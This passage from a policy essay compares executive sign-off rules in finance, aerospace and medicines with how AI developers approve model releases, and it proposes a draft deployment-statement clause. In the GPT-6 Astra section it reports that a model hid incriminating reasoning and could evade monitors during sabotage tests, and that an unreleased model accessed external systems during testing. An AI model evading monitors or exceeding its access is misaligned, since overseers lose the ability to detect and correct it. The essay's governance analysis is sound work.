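British regulators had a similar complaint about banks after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which covered banks from March 2016, insurers from 2018 and most other financial firms from 2019.

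When a firm asks the regulator for approval to appoint a manager under the regime, it sends a statement of responsibilities listing the parts of the business that person will answer for. Unlike an American certification, the statement does not certify any facts about the firm's accounts. Larger firms also keep a map of how all these responsibilities fit together, so that every important area has a manager responsible for it. The "certification" in the regime's name refers to a separate yearly check in which firms confirm that less senior staff are fit for their jobs.

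When a firm breaks a rule, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can look up which manager was responsible. The regulator can then fine that manager or ban them from the industry if it shows that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. It does not have to prove that the manager knew of the breach. A separate offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison, covers a senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail, but prosecutors have never used it.

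Few senior managers have received public penalties, and the best-known cases concern personal conduct. In 2018 the two regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The FCA later banned him for approving a letter to the regulator that misdescribed his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 but reduced the accompanying fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million.

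A smaller case is closer to a decision about releasing a new product. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system that was not ready, and up to 1.9 million of them had trouble using their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB obtained enough assurance that its main supplier was ready to run the system. The PRA punished him for relying too easily on other people's word, and did not have to show that he had lied or known that the system would fail. An American prosecutor could not punish an executive on that basis under section 906.

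The PRA published its own evaluation of the regime in December 2020. About 95 percent of the firms it surveyed said the regime was improving individual behaviour. That is encouraging, but the firms were describing their own conduct to the regulator that supervises them. The staggered start offered a better test, because researchers could compare banks after 2016 with insurers and investment firms that had not yet joined. That comparison would still need care, because banks were also under pressure from many other reforms after the crisis.

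The government now thinks the regime is too burdensome. It announced a review in December 2022 and consulted on changes in July 2025, and the regulators finalised the first set on 22 April 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026). The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) eased the rules on statements of responsibilities, responsibility maps and criminal record checks, among others, and most of the changes took effect on 24 April. The government and the regulators want to halve the regime's overall burden while keeping individual accountability, according to the law firm HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026).

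The remaining reforms depend on Parliament. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026) reports that ministers plan to remove the yearly checks on less senior staff from primary legislation, which would let the regulators design a lighter replacement. Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SMCR to streamline senior manager accountability* (2026) reports that firms had told the regulators the regime was broadly effective but that approvals and yearly checks created needless work. If the reforms proceed as planned, firms will have less paperwork, but a named person will still answer for each major area.

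### The Facebook order

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) claims that it had broken an earlier promise about users' privacy. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) requires Zuckerberg and the company's designated compliance officers to sign a certification every quarter that the privacy programme meets the order "in all material respects". They must also state that the company knows of no material failure that it has not corrected or disclosed. A yearly certification covers the whole order. The documents go to the FTC and the Justice Department.

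The FTC said that any false certification would expose the signatories to individual civil and criminal penalties. James Kohm, the head of its enforcement unit, told NPR (2019) that Zuckerberg could not use willful ignorance as a defense.

The order's wording makes that claim doubtful. Zuckerberg must base his certification on his personal knowledge, sub-certifications from knowledgeable staff, and his review of certain company documents, and he is "entitled to rely, solely" on these. For the quarterly certification, the documents are summaries of privacy reviews and any serious issues raised in reports of data misuse. He therefore cannot claim to have seen nothing, but if his staff send him reassuring papers and he has no other reason for doubt, he can sign a false statement without being at fault. The certification clause also names no penalty and does not require an oath, although other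 reports under the same order must be "sworn under penalty of perjury".

The order allows the chief executive to rely on assurances from management that the company's outside assessor has to verify. The assessor, who examines the privacy programme every two years, must sign a statement that the findings did not rely primarily on management's assertions.

In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to run an effective privacy programme. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* relied largely on the assessor's first report, which had found enough "gaps and weaknesses" to require "substantial additional work". The FTC also alleged that Meta had let some app developers receive users' data after promising to cut them off, and that coding errors in Messenger Kids let children talk to people their parents had not approved.

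These allegations do not show that Zuckerberg signed anything false. The assessor's report covered October 2020 to April 2021, and the certifications began only after the order's first anniversary in April 2021. The problems with developers and Messenger Kids were even older. The heavily redacted public version of the FTC's document contains no accusation of false certification. The American Action Forum, a policy institute critical of the FTC's case, objected that the agency had relied on an outdated report, the first in a series, when another was probably months away.

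The FTC's proposed remedy suggests that the agency did not think the chief executive's signature was enough. The FTC wanted to stop Meta from releasing any new or changed product until the outside assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied fully and had no material gaps. This check would have come before a release, whereas Zuckerberg certifies a quarter or a year that has already ended.

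Meta went to court to stop the FTC from changing the settlement. Judge Timothy Kelly ruled against the company in November 2023, but an appeals court revived the challenge on 16 May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). Meta then asked Kelly again to block the agency (MediaPost, *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*). In November 2026 its lawyer was still arguing that the court alone had authority over the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

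A former employee's lawsuit shows how the clause on personal knowledge might matter. Attaullah Baig, the former head of security at Meta's WhatsApp, says he wrote to Zuckerberg in January 2024 about violations of the FTC order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*. If Zuckerberg read such a letter, he could no longer safely rely on subordinates' assurances that Meta was complying. The allegations remain unproven. Baig also claimed that Meta fired him for speaking up. A judge dismissed that claim in March 2026 but allowed him to try again. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reports that, in the judge's view, Baig had not adequately alleged that he reported the kinds of wrongdoing covered by Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protection. An employee who warns a signatory about a breach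 of a privacy order may therefore have less protection than one who reports a fraud on investors.

### Challenger: another manager signed

Allan McDonald directed the project at Morton Thiokol that built the space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. On 27 January 1986 he was at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida for the launch of *Challenger*, which was due the next morning with seven astronauts aboard. The overnight forecast was as low as 22°F (−6°C). Engineers at the company's plant in Utah feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would not work properly in such cold, and recommended in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C).

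NASA officials challenged the recommendation during a conference call, and Thiokol's managers left the line to discuss it among themselves. Four of them then voted to recommend the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed*. McDonald, who usually signed the consent form, refused. In an interview quoted by Michigan Public (2021), he said he had believed that signing would endanger the crew and that refusing could end his career. Joseph Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president who had voted for the launch, signed in his place. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and everyone aboard died.

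The signature made McDonald think about what he was approving, and he refused to sign, as supporters of personal accountability would hope. His refusal did not stop the launch because the company could have another manager sign instead. McDonald had also tried to keep the decision with the company's engineers. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had asked for the vice president of engineering to take part because it "should be an engineering decision not program management".

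The signed form also left out the engineers' disagreement. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the people who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's original written advice, or that its engineers still opposed the launch after their managers changed position. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. They might have learned about the opposition from a form that had to record who refused to sign and why.

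McDonald revealed the objections at a closed hearing of the commission after a NASA official had passed over them, according to a radio report carried by GPB. Thiokol then demoted him. It reversed the demotion after members of Congress threatened its government contracts, and McDonald went on to lead the redesign of the booster joints. Powerful outsiders saved his career, and a less famous engineer could not have counted on such help.

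### A medicine cannot leave without a signature

In the European Union, a Qualified Person must certify each batch of a finished medicine before it can go on sale. The company usually employs this person or hires one under contract. EU law requires a Qualified Person to have practical experience and a degree in a subject such as pharmacy, medicine or chemistry, and the manufacturer must name the person on its licence. PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* describes the aim as having one individually responsible person whom the authorities can turn to quickly if something goes wrong with a batch.

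According to GMP-Verlag's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, the Qualified Person certifies that the company made and checked each batch in line with national law, the terms of the medicine's approval, and good manufacturing practice, the EU's standards for production. The Qualified Person records the certification in a register that inspectors can demand to see for at least five years.

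One person cannot inspect every ingredient and machine, so the Qualified Person also depends on the work of others. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the EU's guide to these duties, separates what the Qualified Person must ensure personally from 21 other matters where colleagues can do the work. For those, the Qualified Person "should have on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded", as quoted in *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*. The EU rules therefore require the Qualified Person to keep checking that such reliance is justified, whereas the Facebook order gives Zuckerberg a right to rely on his staff.

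A manager who dislikes a Qualified Person's refusal cannot sign in their place, as Kilminster did. The company could look for a second Qualified Person, who would have to meet the same legal standard and take the same personal risk. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who fails in these duties, which threatens the person's livelihood without a criminal trial.

It is still hard to say how many bad batches the rule has stopped. The EU's predecessor introduced it in 1975, and it applies to every manufacturer, so there are no similar European companies without it. American rules give a company's quality control unit, rather than one named person, the power to reject a batch. But comparing European and American medicines would also pick up differences in inspections, prices and factories.

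### Which features went with an effect?

| Rule | What the signatory vouches for or accepts | Main outside readers | Personal penalty | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | The accounts are fair, as far as the signatory knows | Auditors, the SEC and investors | Up to 20 years in prison, rarely used | Accounting manipulation probably fell, but other reforms began at the same time |
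| Senior Managers Regime | Responsibility for a defined part of the firm | The FCA and PRA | Fines and bans, in few public cases | Firms reported better behaviour |
| Facebook order | The privacy programme complies in all material respects | The FTC and Justice Department | Civil and criminal penalties, according to the FTC | No measurement, and no public allegation of a false certification |
| Thiokol's launch form | The company recommends launching | NASA | None specific to the form | One refusal, which did not stop the launch |
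| Qualified Person | A batch meets three sets of requirements | Medicines inspectors | Suspension | No good comparison |

The evidence is strongest for Sarbanes-Oxley, which combines a fairly narrow statement with a severe penalty and expert outside readers. That evidence is only correlational, and nobody can separate the effect of each feature. The narrowness probably helped, because auditors can test a claim about accounts much more easily than a claim that a company behaved well. But it also left managers free to manipulate the business itself, so anyone who writes a narrow statement has to consider what the signatory could do instead.

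The severity of a penalty may matter less than how easily a regulator can impose it. Few executives have been convicted of the offense that can carry a 20-year sentence, which requires proof of what they knew. Penalties under the British regime and the rules for Qualified Persons are much lighter, but authorities can impose them for carelessness. Whether that deters people better is unknown. Abarca's fine was small for a bank executive, although the public finding against him may have hurt him more.

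Outside readers seem to matter because a false or careless signature has no consequences for the signer if nobody checks it. These readers also need to see objections. NASA received a signed recommendation from Thiokol, and it would have helped the officials who made the final decision to know that the man who usually signed such recommendations had refused.

The evidence on safe refusal comes from individual cases, but it is consistent. Smith gave in when his colleagues pressed him, and McDonald held out but a colleague replaced him. Neither had the legal power to stop what he objected to. The Qualified Person has that power, at least until the company finds another Qualified Person willing to sign.

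## Who must sign when an AI developer releases a model today?

Neither California nor the European Union requires a named executive to sign before an AI company releases a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. California came closest in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill that would have required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance, but the governor vetoed it. Some companies have written their own approval rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a second officer normally decide together whether to release a model, while at OpenAI the chief executive decides or designates someone else to do so.

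Developers publish these rules in safety frameworks, which explain how they intend to keep severe risks at an acceptable level. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed twelve such frameworks in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks came before most of the law. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, they served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

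### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal experts draft it, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and their comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took on that role in October 2024. The two officers make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans to deploy models that depend on it. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them.

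So two identifiable people must approve a written document. The policy's approval procedure does not mention a signature, but it makes the approval hard to hide. The two officers must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions. An Anthropic executive who wanted to destroy the report, as Poindexter destroyed the only signed copy of a finding, would have to retrieve it from hundreds of people. Directors can also read objections in the internal comments, whereas the NASA officials who launched *Challenger* could not see the objections to the launch.

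However, approving a Risk Report is different from approving a release, and Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" decisions on development and deployment, but the policy does not specify which decisions are relevant or whether the approval must be in writing. Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

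The rules are looser when Anthropic uses a model only inside the company. It has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that such a model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, so employees may already be using the model when the analysis appears. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must explain how it decided to use the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable, but this review could expose a bad decision only after the company has acted on it.

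The two officers cannot always decide alone. Anthropic may argue that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The extra check is sensible because a company racing its competitors has an obvious reason to find the argument convincing.

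Outside reviewers have a smaller role. Anthropic must obtain at least one external review when a report covers models that could automate much of AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, but it has not promised to.

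Employees who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously, and they can send the report to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic promises to protect reporting employees from retaliation. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review could reveal a missing approval but would not judge whether an approval was wise.

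Executives are also approving something different now. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy set safeguards for each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. An executive approving a model was largely confirming that the company had met a standard fixed in advance. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, arguing that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. The Risk Report must now explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's argument has some force, but an outsider would find it much harder to show that an executive had wrongly approved such a judgement than that a required safeguard was missing.

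### OpenAI

Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, "the CEO or a person designated by them" makes the final decision on whether to deploy a model and accepts any risk that remains after safeguards.

Before the decision, staff compile a Capabilities Report on what the model can do. If the model may be dangerous, they also write a Safeguards Report on how the company would prevent severe harm and how well those measures work. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviews both reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or conclude that the safeguards are inadequate and propose better ones.

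The group has no veto. OpenAI's leadership can decide without it, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve for one year at a time, and its chair, who has the final word within the group. A member who objects too often could lose the seat. The group's main protection against being ignored is that OpenAI must document its decisions and reasoning, so there is a record if the chief executive overrules the group.

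The board has more power. It can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from the company's leaders. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) added that the committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. These powers are useful only if the board hears about a problem in time. The framework does not require the board to approve a release beforehand, even when OpenAI lowers its safeguards because a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In that case OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

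The chief executive's right to designate someone else is the weakest part of the arrangement. A chief executive could use it routinely because the company releases many models, or once to avoid a decision that might go badly. The framework's rules on decision-making do not require OpenAI to name the designated person publicly. In the Zurich experiment, leaders who passed an unfair choice to a deputy were blamed much less for it.

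On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws (OpenAI, 2026). The framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law. It makes OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees the risks, responsible for following the EU's code of practice. If the remaining risk is acceptable, "the model may be approved", but the framework does not identify who approves it and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail.

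OpenAI identifies the decision-maker in a policy it wrote for itself, but the document it wrote to satisfy regulators leaves responsibility with two companies. That document does give job titles for the officers who may propose changes to it, including the general counsel and the heads of safety systems and preparedness.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates |
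| Who advises | Internal experts, and usually trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members leadership appoints |
| Who can overrule them | The board and the trust must agree when the case depends heavily on competitors' risks | The board can reverse a decision, and its safety committee can delay a release |
| How employees can object | Anonymous or named reports, with a choice of recipient | Reports under the company's policy on raising concerns |
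| What is in writing | The Risk Report and internal comments on it | The advisory group's decision and reasoning, and a justification for accepting the risk |
| Signature | Not mentioned in the approval rules | Not mentioned in the approval rules |
| What outsiders see | A redacted Risk Report, with external review in some cases | Test results and the reasoning for deployment, with redactions |

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

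Other developers have been less specific about who decides. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability can become generally available only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google has several internal councils that do this kind of review. A council can draw on more expertise than one executive, but each member can later claim to have relied on the others.

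Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 left the release decision to senior decision-makers, advised by internal and outside experts. It did not tie the decision to one office. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 came closer to individual responsibility by providing for "risk owners", each in charge of reducing a particular kind of danger, such as help with weapons or the loss of human control. But a risk owner does not necessarily decide whether to release the model, and may lack the authority to stop its release.

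### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how little the public may learn about an approval, even when the company says a lot about the risks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the company's framework. OpenAI was also dealing with a security incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing, and that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one kind and was preparing a new version of the *Preparedness Framework*.

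OpenAI released Astra 16 days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. But Astra did better than its predecessor at resisting misuse and in tests of whether it stayed within its authority.

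Someone weighed these findings and decided that the safeguards were good enough, but the overview uses "we" throughout and doesn't identify that person. A reader can't tell whether chief executive Sam Altman made the decision or designated someone else, or what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. OpenAI has published its account of the risks, but no individual has publicly vouched for it. If the company followed its own framework, it has an internal record of the group's advice.

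OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical report, describes stricter controls on use inside the company. Astra models had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before employees could use them widely as coding agents. A monitoring system alerted people who could stop a task, and OpenAI paused work that did not comply with the new safeguards. Such tests can block a model without an executive intervening, but people still choose the tests and the passing score.

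The system card also shows one difficulty with asking anyone to vouch for a model. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its explanation of the alignment tests' limits, adding that not observing failures did not prove that the model was reliable in every setting. On 22 September it corrected some scores on a health test because it had set the test up wrongly. An executive who had certified the system card on the day of release would have certified some incorrect figures, probably in good faith.

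Outsiders have since gained more access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. They publish their own conclusions, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Their work may help the public judge whether a release was reasonable, but they are not responsible for approving the release.

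### The officer's statement in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required a person to sign claims about safety. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. In its final form, it mainly covered models whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

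Earlier versions of the bill required the company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly certification of compliance, which the company would have sent to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. They made some false certifications perjury, which in California can bring up to four years in prison. Opponents in the technology industry warned that founders could go to prison for misjudging an unpredictable technology. Wiener replied that perjury requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake would not count.

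Wiener was right about the law, and Scrushy's acquittal suggests that proving an executive's knowledge would also have been difficult in practice. But the objection had some merit, because earlier versions of the bill asked developers for "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. An executive could not check that as easily as a sales figure, so a cautious one might have hesitated to sign even when the model was safe.

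In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that removed the bill's perjury provisions and its proposed new agency, and changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The remaining penalties were civil. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer would still have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, now addressed to the state's attorney general.

The final version required a statement assessing the harm the model might cause and the risk that the company's safety plan would not prevent it. The statement also had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including which materials the officer had read, what testing supported the statement, and which outsiders the officer had relied on. In this respect it was stronger than many certifications used in finance. An officer who had read only a reassuring summary would have had to disclose that or lie. By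 contrast, the Facebook order specifies what Zuckerberg may rely on.

But a developer could have released a model before an officer signed the first statement, which was due up to 30 days after the developer began using the model or made it available. Before training the model, the developer would separately have had to designate senior staff to oversee its safety plan.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He mainly objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them in risky settings, while smaller ones might be just as dangerous. We therefore can't infer much from the veto about whether he would have accepted a requirement for an officer's signature in a different bill.

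### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law exactly a year after the veto and took effect in January 2026. It does not include the officer's statement, and it lets the company choose who decides whether to deploy a frontier model. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, explain how it reviews risks when making that decision, and describe its internal governance. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release.

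SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also prohibits a large developer from making false statements about whether it follows its own framework. These rules do some of what a certification would do, since a company that published a dishonest safety report could be fined up to $1 million for each violation. However, the company would pay the fine, which would be trivial for a firm of OpenAI's size, and no executive has to sign the report.

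SB 53 requires large developers to let employees who work on safety report serious dangers anonymously, and to share those reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. An executive who has received a warning will find it harder to claim ignorance later, so the reports could serve part of the purpose of a signature. However, a quarterly report might reach the executive weeks after a release.

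Whether the law covers a model depends on how much computing power went into it. OpenAI says its *Preparedness Framework* does not rely on such legal thresholds, so the company's own approval rules could apply to a dangerous model that the law does not cover.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for complying with their safety plans. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended law, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish frameworks, report safety incidents within 72 hours and register with a new state office. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the developer is responsible, and no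 executive has to vouch for a model before its release.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on a general-purpose model's "provider", which is normally a company. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers from the models' advanced capabilities. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

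The safety chapter divides responsibility more carefully than the American laws. A company can meet the requirement in these ways:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- Executives who run research or products own the risks that come from their work.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them.
- An internal auditor or someone similar checks whether the system works.

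This resembles the responsibility maps that British banks must keep. British regulators can fine the executive whose area went wrong, but the code does not give any regulator that power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before putting a model on the market, a company that follows the code must also send the Commission's AI Office a report. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what conditions would undermine that justification, and how the company decided to proceed. This is the closest current equivalent to sending Congress a finding, because an official outside the organisation receives the reasons in writing, although the code does not require the decision-maker to sign them. OpenAI's promise to document a justification and the "reasonably foreseeable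 conditions" that would undermine it closely follows this part of the code.

The AI Act does require a signature for high-risk systems, a different group of products that includes software that ranks job applicants or decides who can borrow money. Providers of these systems must draw up a declaration of conformity stating that the system meets the act's requirements. The declaration must give the signer's name and job and state on whose behalf they are signing. The provider must keep it available to national authorities for ten years.

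This signature identifies a person but leaves legal responsibility with the provider, which issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility". The duty applies to the finished system, so if a software firm used GPT-6 Astra to build a tool for screening job applicants, that firm would sign for the tool, and OpenAI would not have to sign for Astra. Nobody has had to sign one of these declarations yet, because the duty has not taken effect. It was due to begin in August 2026 for systems like the screening tool, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

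### Proposals in Congress

The chief executives of Alphabet and Meta must certify their companies' financial reports under Sarbanes-Oxley, but federal law requires no similar certification of an AI model's safety. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none has become law.

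Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. A company would have to persuade an official that its model was safe, which is a much stronger check than publishing a report. But approval can also make it less clear who is responsible, because a company whose approved model caused harm could cite the approval in its defence. It would then matter a great deal whether an executive had personally vouched for the application.

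The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. This liability would give companies a financial reason to be careful, and victims would not have to find out which executive approved the release. But it may do little to discourage an executive who expects the company or its insurers to pay. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so an executive certifying compliance would have less to certify.

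## Could AI executives be made to sign as presidents do?

No published proposal for AI companies seems to be based on the covert action finding, although several contain parts of the idea. A legislature could combine those parts into a duty much like the president's. It is less clear whether that duty would restrain a chief executive who meant to misuse a model.

### Published proposals

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest proposal. A named person would own every consequential decision about a frontier model, and the company would record the decision before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary that named anyone who had overridden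 a warning, but not the people who gave it, so that junior staff could object safely.

The proposal covers choices made long before a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. An appendix lists fifty older ways of controlling decisions, including the engineer's stamp and the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. The list omits the presidential finding but includes a similar rule from Sweden's constitution of 1809, under which the king's decision was void unless a minister also signed it, and the minister answered for it. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea. The authors accept that the theories they draw on do not show that their measures would work.

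In 2025 Anthropic proposed that each developer name a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for its safety framework. Before deploying a frontier model, the developer would also have to confirm that it had put the framework into practice. But the proposal did not require the named officer to make that confirmation.

Other proposals put responsibility on the company. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make a developer liable for any catastrophic harm its model caused, even if the victims could not prove a defect. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues for new forms of corporate liability because thousands of people may contribute to a product without any one of them intending or foreseeing the harm. A company with a poor safety culture could then count as reckless. This is a good argument about who caused a harm, but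 someone still decides to release the model, and a signature would identify that person.

The bills before Congress also focus on companies and regulators. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, promises civil penalties for violations of the SAFE AI Act. Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could have suspended a model provisionally for 45 days. A longer order would have required the government to make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and would have expired after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The summary describes no matching duty for the executive who releases a model.

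British financial regulators considered making one senior manager at each firm separately responsible for AI, but the feedback they received was generally against it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. A parliamentary committee has since asked the Financial Conduct Authority to issue guidance by the end of 2026 on what it expects of senior managers when a firm's use of AI causes harm, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports. Both efforts concern financial firms that use AI, and neither would require an AI developer's chief executive to sign off on a new model.

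Research on insiders who might use AI to seize power mainly proposes dividing authority. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, treats senior executives as the most significant security threat inside an AI company. It recommends independent boards, separate teams for different stages of development, and a requirement that several people approve access to any model that lacks safeguards.

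### A draft clause

The following draft adapts the law on findings to a company. It calls the signed document a deployment statement.

1. The chief executive must sign a deployment statement before the company uses a frontier model for anything except training and testing. The company needs another statement before it gives outsiders access, and before any test in which the model could attack outside systems if it escaped.
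2. The chief executive may not delegate the signature. The head of safety must also sign or attach a written refusal with reasons. After a refusal, the board must vote before the company goes ahead.
3. The statement must identify the exact model, the permitted uses and users, the safeguards, the known test failures and any unresolved objections from staff. It must describe what evidence would make the company withdraw the model. The chief executive must list the documents he or she read and the people he or she relied on.
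4. A regulator and an independent auditor must each receive a complete signed copy and return a dated receipt. The company must publish the signatory's name, the date, and whether the head of safety refused.
5. A statement cannot approve anything that happened before both receipts arrived.
6. The company needs a new statement if it removes a safeguard, adds a new kind of user, use or tool, or finds that the model has become significantly more dangerous. Every statement lapses after a year, or 30 days after a new chief executive takes office.
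7. Nobody may put a model into use without the receipts, and the company may not punish anyone who refuses to do so.
8. No statement can authorise a model that secretly serves a particular person or group.
9. The company pays a daily fine for deploying a model without a valid statement. A regulator may fine or ban a signatory who was careless about the facts. Prosecutors may charge anyone who knowingly signs a false statement or orders a deployment without one.

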